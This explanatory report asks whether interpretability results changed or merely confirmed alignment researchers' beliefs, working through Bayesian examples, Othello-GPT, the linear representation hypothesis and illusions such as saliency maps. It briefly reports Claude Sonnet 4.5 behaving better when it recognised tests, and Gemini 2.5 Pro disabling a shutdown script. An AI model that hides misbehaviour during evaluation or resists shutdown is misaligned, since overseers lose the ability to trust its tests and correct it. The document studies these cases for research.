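# Did interpretability findings change alignment researchers' beliefs or confirm them?

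## What is interpretability meant to do for alignment?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Many interpretability researchers hope to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One reason they give is that their work reduces researchers' confusion about how such systems think. That can only be true if findings change what researchers believe. But a finding can also become famous because it vividly illustrates something they already believed, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

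Most of the findings discussed here come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the internal computations that produce a behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the branch's most ambitious aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. The branch grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed one of its founders, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in 2025.

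### How a network can work without anyone knowing how

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write a training program that sets the weights. The program starts with random weights and works through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly measuring how badly the network predicts the next word and shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers can read every number in the finished network, but they cannot say why it produced one word and not another, because nobody chose any of those numbers for a purpose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats a description from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and pioneer of interpretability, that such systems are grown more than they are built.

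As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations, thousands per layer in a large model. Researchers can record these activations, overwrite them and run the model again. They look in the activations for features, which are patterns that seem to stand for a recognisable concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. They therefore defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons.

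Researchers can use a direction as a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they add to or subtract from activations to change a network's behaviour. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (4, 1, 3) on a prompt that reads like a safety test and (1, 1, 2) on a similar prompt from ordinary use. The steering vector is the difference, (3, 0, 1). If a new prompt gives (5, 2, 2), subtracting the vector leaves (2, 2, 1), and the network continues computing as if the prompt looked less like a test.

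The same three numbers can serve as a crude linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from activations. (Researchers normally train one on many labelled examples.) The probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results. The test prompt scores 15 and the ordinary prompt 5, so we can classify anything above 10 as a test. The new prompt scores 17 before steering and 7 after it. A probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers also intervene and check whether behaviour changes.

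*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) describes how Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team doubts that the vector itself carried some concept related to misbehaviour, but counts this as a confounder to check.

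Steering and probing require researchers to know which concept they are after. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing x badly and for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. Researchers then name a feature by looking at which texts activate it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Some teams that invested heavily in the method were later disappointed by it.

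### Detecting, auditing and editing

The most direct hope is that interpretability will reveal bad behaviour that a model's outputs conceal. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) describes auditing as a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf. Developers inspect a trained system and, if it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and train again. Hubinger limits the claim to systems that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for models, and reports an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

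Researchers can also edit a model once they have found the right feature. Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge and got a version of Claude that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A more contested proposal is to use interpretability tools during training to reward a model for having the right internals. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, doubted that a tool would keep working under this pressure, since training might produce a model that passes the tool's checks but still has the problem. Others in Nanda's discussion group had the opposite intuition, that the tool could steer training away from deceptive models before they became sophisticated.

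Interpretability can be useful in all these ways without changing anyone's beliefs about AI systems. For example, a probe that detects lies is useful even to a researcher who always expected models to lie.

### The argument from confusion

None of the 20 arguments on Nanda's list explicitly mentions reducing confusion, but a few come close. One is that interpretability might uncover principles that let researchers extrapolate from today's systems to later ones. Another is that it could provide evidence for or against theorised threats, such as a model that ends up with a different goal from the one its developers trained for. A third is simply that it is hard to imagine how understanding a black box would not help. When Nanda's group scored 19 of the arguments, evidence about threats came fourth, prediction of future systems seventh, and the general argument for understanding fifteenth. Nanda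 warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff scores seriously, but they suggest that the group found the practical arguments easier to support.

Olah and colleagues had made a fuller case two years earlier. They drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that before a field has a settled paradigm, its members disagree about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge a result. They thought this described interpretability well. As a remedy, they proposed studying networks as biologists study organisms, by making small claims that an experiment can refute. For example, a researcher who understands a circuit (a set of features and the weights that connect them) should be able to predict the effect of editing those weights. Enough such claims might become a foundation for larger ones. In 2023, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* still described current work as laying that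 foundation, with superposition as an obstacle.

*Zoom In* also describes neurons that nobody on the team had anticipated. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, and they seem to help an image classifier find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Anyone might guess that an image classifier has curve detectors, but a discovery like this one adds a hypothesis the researchers had not considered.

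Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares the benefit of interpretability to a programmer's first use of a proper debugger after long relying on print statements. The programmer suddenly notices wrong assumptions, including some they did not know they were making. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, adds that this kind of knowledge is more likely to hold for future systems that look very different from current ones.

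Interpretability is meant to correct alignment researchers' mistaken ideas about how models work, by letting them look inside. Researchers talk about a model's goals, beliefs and intentions, but whether models have any is an open question. Very different internal mechanisms could produce the same well-behaved output, and researchers who assume the wrong one will design tests and training methods that don't suit the actual model. Amodei makes a related point about the old dispute over whether AI systems will deceive people and seek power. The arguments are theoretical, and some people find them compelling while others find them laughable, but evidence from inside models might settle the dispute.

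It is less clear how much understanding interpretability can provide. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of explanation researchers can devise. One commenter replied that people probably can't fully understand a large model anyway, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind.

### Why critics doubt it

The best-known critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023), responds to Nanda's list nearly item by item. Several of its objections concern confusion in particular.

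Segerie's main objection to using interpretability for prediction is that it explains phenomena only after they have been noticed. Researchers saw "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data, before they looked inside to explain it. Nanda had cited induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, as evidence that models can gain abilities abruptly. Segerie answers that ordinary measurements during training had already shown the jump, and that interpretability only linked it to a component.

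Segerie held that interpretability had so far taught researchers nothing about deception, and that conceptual work had taught them more. A circuit diagram can also make people feel they understand a system when they don't, and some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image later turned out to be misleading. Segerie's best argument for the field is outreach, because interpretability attracts newcomers and makes good demonstrations.

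Some of this is out of date. Anthropic has since used steering in a pre-release safety audit of Sonnet 4.5, a kind of practical contribution Segerie did not expect. The audit is weaker evidence for the argument from confusion, since the DeepMind team stresses that the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. The same team gives an example that favours Segerie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and traced the behaviour to confusion over conflicting instructions. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This reduced the researchers' confusion about an alarming behaviour without any study of the model's internals.

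Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety, replied beneath Segerie's post that its whole approach was wrong for new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability was worth pursuing because it was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie answered that one could defend any research that way, and that time and money are limited. Christopher Potts gives a more concrete example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, where he says the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Segerie accepts that induction heads helped with model design but counts this as a harm, because it speeds up AI more than it makes AI safe. Potts and Segerie agree that the finding changed what some engineers did, but neither says it changed a view about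 alignment.

One exchange in that thread comes close to the question of belief change. Researchers had trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, and when they altered those activations, the predicted moves changed to match. Segerie liked the result for outreach but said the network's skill at Othello should have been enough to make the point. A commenter who works on theories of deep learning called it the most striking result in interpretability, because most such theories gave no reason to expect it. Both reactions are reasonable, and they differ because the two readers started from different beliefs.

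### Three things a finding can change beliefs about

So far, this report has used "belief" for views on three subjects: how models work inside, how hard alignment is, and how useful interpretability is compared with other research. A finding can change a researcher's view on one without changing the others. How much it should change confidence in a claim depends on how much more likely the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false, and this can differ greatly for claims about the three subjects.

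The unexpected edge-finding neurons changed beliefs about how models work inside, but gave no reason to think alignment easier or harder. With Sonnet 4.5, the jump from 0% to 8% is evidence about how hard alignment is, because it showed that a model can look better aligned than it is by recognising the test. A simple steering vector exposed the problem, which is evidence about the usefulness of interpretability, or at least of the tools that came out of it. The result revealed little about how the model works inside.

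Researchers can also become less optimistic about interpretability as they learn more about how models work. The DeepMind team cites self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, making the experiment's result misleading. Learning this improves their understanding of models but makes interpretability look less promising. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, in large part because of technical barriers, and a person can reach that view by learning a lot about networks.

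Even people who know each other's work well confuse these beliefs. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo criticised the general turn in AI safety towards modest engineering fixes and asked for more fundamental science. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind inferred that Ngo thought alignment extremely hard and catastrophe likely, but Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah admitted that his inference had been overconfident, though he still found the combination of views strange. They were debating which research is worth doing, but they argued almost entirely from their general views of alignment and hardly mentioned anything researchers had found inside a model.

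## What separates belief change from confirmation?

A finding changes someone's belief if it shifts the probability they assign to a claim or adds a possibility they had not considered. It confirms a belief if it agrees with what they already thought. The two overlap because a result that agrees with a belief can also be a good reason to hold it more firmly. Whether a confirmation is informative depends on how much the result should change a person's confidence and how the opposite result would have changed it.

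### The same result for two readers

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a language model internally represents that it is being tested. The believer thinks this is 90% likely, and the doubter thinks it is 20% likely. A team searches the model's activations for this signal. If the signal exists, the team has only a 60% chance of finding it, because they might look in the wrong layer. If it doesn't exist, they still have a 20% chance of reporting one, because their probe might respond to something else that accompanies tests, such as formal wording.

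The team reports success. This result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and that number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The believer starts at odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 27 to 1, a probability of 96.4%. The doubter starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 3 to 4, a probability of 42.9%.

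Both multiplied their odds by three, so the evidence was equally strong for both. But the believer's probability rose by about 6 percentage points and the doubter's by 23. The doubter would probably call this a change of mind, while the believer would say they had expected it. So whether a finding changes beliefs or confirms them depends on whose beliefs we mean.

### Changing a belief can increase uncertainty

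According to the argument from confusion, findings should leave researchers less confused. One might try to measure this with entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. For a claim with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when a person is certain and 1 bit when they think the claim is as likely as a coin landing heads. This table gives each researcher's credence, with the entropy in brackets:

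| | Before | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% (0.47 bits) | 96.4% (0.22 bits) | 81.8% (0.68 bits) |
| Doubter | 20% (0.72 bits) | 42.9% (0.99 bits) | 11.1% (0.50 bits) |

The successful result changed the doubter's belief much more than the believer's, but it left the doubter almost as uncertain as possible and made the believer more certain. If we judged findings by how much certainty they produce, this one would seem to have helped only the person who already agreed with it.

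Before the result came in, the doubter could expect to learn more from the experiment than the believer. The doubter gave success a 28% chance, so their entropy afterwards, averaged over both outcomes, would be 0.64 bits, a drop of 0.08. The believer could expect a drop of only 0.04 bits. A particular result can leave a person more uncertain, even though an experiment never raises their expected uncertainty.

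Entropy also leaves out much of what people mean by confusion. If the claim is true, the doubter is more accurate at 43% than at 20%, despite feeling less sure. Entropy covers only the possibilities a person has thought of, so someone who has never considered the right explanation can have very low entropy and still be badly confused.

### What a failed test should cost

Imagine that the believer faces 100 situations like this one. By their own lights, the claim is true in 90 of them and false in 10. The test succeeds in 54 of the 90 and in 2 of the 10, so there are 56 successes, and the claim is true in 54 of those (96.4%). In the other 44 situations the test fails, and the claim is true in 36 of those (81.8%). The 54 and the 36 add up to the 90 that the believer started with. In general, for a claim H and a result E,

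P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the person's credence before the test, and the right side is the average of their possible credences afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The equality of the two sides is called conservation of expected evidence. It follows from probability theory, where it is known as the law of total expectation.

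If the believer would stay at 90% after a failure but rise to 96.4% after a success, their average credence after the test is 93.6%. They expect the test to raise their confidence, so they should have been more confident already. The rise to 96.4% after a success is justified only if they would have fallen to 81.8% after a failure.

The rise and fall in confidence need not be the same size. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. A long-shot experiment can therefore raise a believer's confidence a lot if it succeeds and lower it only slightly if it fails.

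We can ask anyone who welcomes a finding what they would have concluded from the opposite result. Written forecasts are useful because people answer this question more reliably before they know the result. Afterwards, they can easily persuade themselves that the opposite result would have come from a flawed experiment.

### Five possible outcomes

A finding matters most obviously when it reverses a belief, so that someone who thought a claim probably false now thinks it probably true. Reversals take stronger evidence than one might expect. The first success raised the doubter's estimate only to 42.9%, and a second, independent success of the same strength would raise it to 69%. So a researcher can respond correctly to a good finding and still not announce a change of mind.

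A finding can also confirm a belief and still be informative. The believer's move from 90% to 96.4% is an example, because a failure would have lowered their confidence.

Sometimes a finding introduces a hypothesis that nobody had considered, as with the edge-finding neurons in Olah's image classifier. Bayes' rule is poorly suited to these cases because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list, and a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. To add a new hypothesis, a person must take probability away from the old ones, and the rule doesn't determine how much. They must also work out how well the new hypothesis would have predicted the evidence they have already used. They can reserve some probability for "something else", but they can't calculate how likely a result would be under a theory nobody has stated.

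A finding may instead change researchers' vocabulary. They may split one concept into two or redefine a term, and then ask different questions. This can be progress even if nobody's credence in any claim has changed. It also makes belief change harder to track, because someone who gave a statement 80% credence last year and gives it 80% today may now mean something different by it.

Finally, a finding may be vivid but provide little evidence. If a result is only 1.05 times as likely under the believer's view as under the rival view, for example, the believer should go from 90% to 90.4% and the doubter from 20% to 20.8%, though either may remember the result for years. An observer can't easily tell a believer impressed by a vivid result from one whose belief has survived a risky test, because both say they are now more confident, even though they would have reacted differently if the result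 had gone against them.

### Othello-GPT as a risky test

Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, is an example of an informative confirmation. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

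Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The team then altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network began predicting moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

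Othello-GPT's apparently nonlinear board representation was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all rely on some version of it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls expecting that the network really used simpler linear features and that the nonlinear probe computed the board from them. But Nanda counted the successful edits as moderate evidence against this. A truly nonlinear representation would have contradicted many of Nanda's beliefs about how computation maps onto activations and made Nanda notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability.

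The clue was a single neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves and White the even ones, so in both cases the opponent held D1 and the player about to move held E2. The network was labelling discs "mine" and "theirs", which makes sense for a system that predicts both players' moves.

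A small example shows why the first linear probes failed. Suppose one number inside the network is +1 when a square holds the mover's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A linear probe for "mine" can read this number with one fixed weight. A linear probe for "black" can't, because a black disc gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so any weight that helps on Black's turns does equal harm on White's. A nonlinear probe can flip the sign depending on whose turn it is, which is what Nanda suspected Li's probe had learned to do.

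Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. Linear probes for black and white reached about 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" passed 99%. They could also flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding one vector to its activations at each layer. The network then averaged 0.10 errors in predicting the legal moves, compared with 0.12 using Li's more complicated method and 2.7 with no edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same linear encoding in a separately trained network.

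Informed people disagreed about how this test would turn out, which suggests the hypothesis could have failed it. Nanda later learned that Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought it was genuinely nonlinear. The result strengthened Olah's belief, which had been at risk. It seems to have reversed the view of Wattenberg, who went on to co-author the follow-up, at least about this network.

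The result also added a hypothesis. Anyone who had considered only two hypotheses, a linear code for black and white and a nonlinear one, would have read Li's data as strong evidence for the nonlinear code. Reweighing those two could not have led them to "mine" and "theirs". Nanda did better by allowing for a linear code in some unknown set of features, but had to look inside the network to identify those features.

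Failure would have been weaker evidence than success, since someone who finds no linear code may have tried the wrong labels. For example, a researcher might think there is an 80% chance that a linear code exists. They might also think a weekend's search has a 30% chance of finding the code if it exists, and a 1% chance of turning up something equally convincing if it doesn't. Success would raise their estimate above 99%, but failure would lower it only to 74%. The larger rise is justified because they expected the search to fail about three times in four.

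The 1% figure matters most here, because the chance of a false success grows if researchers can keep trying new labels until something looks linear. If that chance were 15%, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, and success would raise the researcher's confidence to 89%. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar worry. If a network that calculates gravity has a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects, we could describe the neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They concede that the natural choice may be subjective. In the Othello case, there are good reasons to think the labels were not just convenient. One relabelling worked for the whole board, it follows from the symmetry of the game, and edits based on it changed the network's predictions as expected.

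The finding's effect on other beliefs depended on the reader. Nanda was already convinced that a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence could learn a model of the world that produced the sequence, so for him the result was at most a vivid example of this. In the LessWrong comments on Nanda's post, one reader reported becoming slightly more confident that language models learn about the world from text alone. The reader had previously given more weight to the objection that many different worlds could produce the same text.

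The same reader questioned Nanda's broader lesson that neural networks can be deeply understood, because researchers might keep explaining circuits without ever noticing the ones they could not explain. Nanda agreed that the Othello work was not notable evidence against this possibility and said that the question seemed basically unfalsifiable. He still argued that each success makes it more likely that any limit to understanding is further away. Conservation of expected evidence implies that successes can support this optimistic view only if researchers would recognise reaching the limit and count it against the view. If they would move on to an easier circuit instead, even a long run of successes is weak evidence for the view.

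In the second half of games, the network often computed its legal moves before it had finished computing the state of the board. This puzzled Nanda and colleagues, who suspected that the network also used simpler shortcuts once few squares were empty. Their analysis made them more confident about how the network represents the board, but they also learned that it didn't always need the full board to find legal moves.

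### What happened to the general claim

The linear representation hypothesis is about neural networks in general, but Othello-GPT is one small network playing one game. Suppose the rival view is that about half of all features are linear. The Othello result would have had about a 50% chance under that view, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "all features are linear" is at most 2. Someone who gave that hypothesis a 20% chance beforehand should now give it at most 33%. Nanda called the result moderate evidence and warned about extrapolating from a toy model.

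Smith argued in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) that researchers had left the general claim that networks represent features as linear directions too vague to test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues adopt Smith's distinction between a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers only some. One genuine counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because any failure can be treated as an exception. Researchers who rely on linear tools need an intermediate claim to hold, that the features they care about are close enough to linear in the model they are studying. Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that take linearity as a working assumption and six that report counterexamples.

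Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report one of the counterexamples in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a short list of symbols. They first hypothesised that each position in the list had its own linear subspace, meaning its own set of directions. Swapping symbols on this assumption worked with 100% accuracy in the largest networks but never worked in the smallest. A second linear hypothesis, based on pairs of neighbouring symbols, also failed on the smallest networks.

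The researchers then looked at how the small networks updated their memory and noticed that each new symbol was stored at a smaller scale than the one before, much as 0.47 holds a 4 and a 7 in one number at different scales. They called these "onion" representations because one recovers the list by peeling off a layer at a time. Edits based on this idea worked 83% to 87% of the time in the two smallest networks. The standard hypothesis failed informatively, because the researchers had stated what it implied before they saw it fail, and they then found an alternative they had not started with. The result refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, but the larger networks tended to use linear codes, which suggests that the onion representations were partly due to limited memory.

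A different challenge came from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single line would represent the week poorly because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. By editing positions on the circle, the team also found evidence that two of the models used it for sums such as "two days after Saturday".

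Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah acknowledged that his team's earlier definition had combined two ideas. One is that each feature is a single direction. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so the network combines them by adding their patterns and represents a more intense feature by scaling up its pattern. Olah thought the second mattered much more. The weekday circle contradicts the first but can fit the second, and Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction in a later version of their paper. Olah also said that if features did not add and scale in this way, it would be "back to the drawing board". Onion representations do break the scaling rule, because the size of a pattern indicates a symbol's position, but so far the evidence for them comes from small networks on a toy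 task.

Narrowing the linear representation hypothesis changes what the term means. I would not dismiss that as an excuse, since the narrower claim can still fail and the Othello result still supports it. But someone who says "I still believe the linear representation hypothesis" may have changed their view.

The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* set out to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis was true, but soon turned to asking what it meant, since researchers had studied at least three different things under that name. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it is a family of claims. For example, evidence that a probe can read a feature is not automatically evidence that adding the probe's numbers to the activations will change that feature. People often treat a probe and a steering vector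 as the same direction because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but the two respond differently to a change of units. If we measure one activation in units half as large, its value doubles. The matching entry of a steering vector must then double as well, while the matching entry of a probe must halve to give the same reading. Nanda and colleagues tested both reading and changing features on Othello-GPT, which makes their result stronger than probe accuracy alone.

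Opinion has moved against the strong hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for current types of language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Smith later wrote that the title of the 2024 essay should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong", and that the view, once extremely widespread in interpretability, had become much less so. Smith doubted that the essay had caused much of the shift.

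Olah had suggested that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence that its circle of weekdays was a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had reported shifts of roughly this kind. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran a stricter test in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measuring the shifts with explicit clock times. Later hours moved the representation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" to the prompt moved it about as far. Pushing the model's activations around the circle barely changed its predictions about the hour of day. The researchers concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful in between. Someone who took the circle as proof of a continuous feature should now be less confident of that, although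 the finding that the days form a circle still stands.

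## Can a striking result persuade without adding evidence?

A vivid result, such as the circle of weekdays, can persuade people of more than it shows. Psychologists have studied this effect by making explanations more appealing without making them better.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience irrelevant to the explanation.

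One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, an effect called the "curse of knowledge". The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The neuroscience versions added that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. Any judgement must involve some brain circuit, so this addition doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

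The 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts. It also made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study online with 430 people and broadly confirmed its result. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, though it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small gap, and even some experienced academics rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

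The same team had tried one item on 887 biology and biochemistry students over the years. The students preferred the good explanation without neuroscience, but this became clear only after about 400 had taken part. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found that neuroscience has a mild effect on how laypeople judge explanations. It affects how satisfying they find an explanation more than how convincing they find it, so these studies are better evidence about what people enjoy reading than about what they come to believe.

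Brain images are less persuasive than many psychologists thought. After failing to build on a well-known finding that a brain image makes the accompanying text more credible, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. They concluded in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* that the image had little or no influence. The review *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* traces the belief to two widely cited studies and also finds little support for it. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* had warned that the original work on irrelevant neuroscience might appeal to readers because it confirmed what they already thought.

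Explanations of AI models can contain the same kind of filler. "The model refused because its refusal feature was active" seems to describe a mechanism, but it may only repeat that the model refused. Neuroscientists can often spot irrelevant neuroscience because they know a lot about what brain regions do. Interpretability researchers have much less settled knowledge about models, so they depend more on control experiments.

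### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. If the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, traces the bird's outline, a reader would naturally think the network had recognised it by its shape. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the map would look different if the network had learned nothing about birds.

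*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. It replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps however many layers were randomised. A second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still plausibly highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Even an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network, produced similar images.

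A small example shows how this can happen. One method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), two from a black background and two from a digit:

| | Gradients | Brightness × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (2, −1, 3, −2) | (0, 0, 2.7, −1.6) |
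| Random network | (−1, 4, −2, 1) | (0, 0, −1.8, 0.8) |

The background scores zero because it is black, whatever the network has learned, so a map that shows only the size of each product makes both networks seem to focus on the digit and ignore the background. It also hides that the two networks differ in whether each pixel of the digit counts for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues saw this on real images. The bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they started.

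The methods that failed produce much the same picture for a network that has learned nothing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The bird's outline comes from the photograph and is little evidence about the network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, so their maps do depend on what the network learned, although they could still highlight the wrong pixels.

Researchers still use the check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps change a great deal when the weights are random.

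### A neuron with three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron in a language model is to read the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. Someone who read those sentences alone would have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs.

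The team then tested the same neuron on other texts. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On novels, its top sentences described people pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Many other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text.

To check whether the patterns were real, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing if the sentences had been chosen for strong activation or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%) but in only 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). The patterns were therefore real, and they look like good evidence that single neurons stand for concepts.

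But the team also ranked sentences along 33 random directions, and both annotators found a pattern in 27 of those sets (82%). When a neuron is compared with a random direction, its likelihood ratio drops from almost 6 to about 1. The ratio of almost 6 still shows that BERT organises sentences by their content or form, but finding a pattern is no longer a reason to think that a particular neuron has a particular meaning.

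Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly through geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the cluster farthest out in a given direction differs between datasets. The team did find some directions that tracked a concept more widely, so they advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

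Researchers also disagree about what counts as an illusion. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues applied the label to methods that change a model's behaviour by editing a subspace of its activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under that definition, though they credited Makelov and colleagues' examples with advancing the field.

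### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders do not require single neurons to have meanings. They produce so many features that researchers usually have a language model describe them. To score a description, researchers show a language model passages with some words highlighted and ask whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts where the feature is active. A reader who saw thousands of such features with high scores would probably believe the network had learned thousands of concepts.

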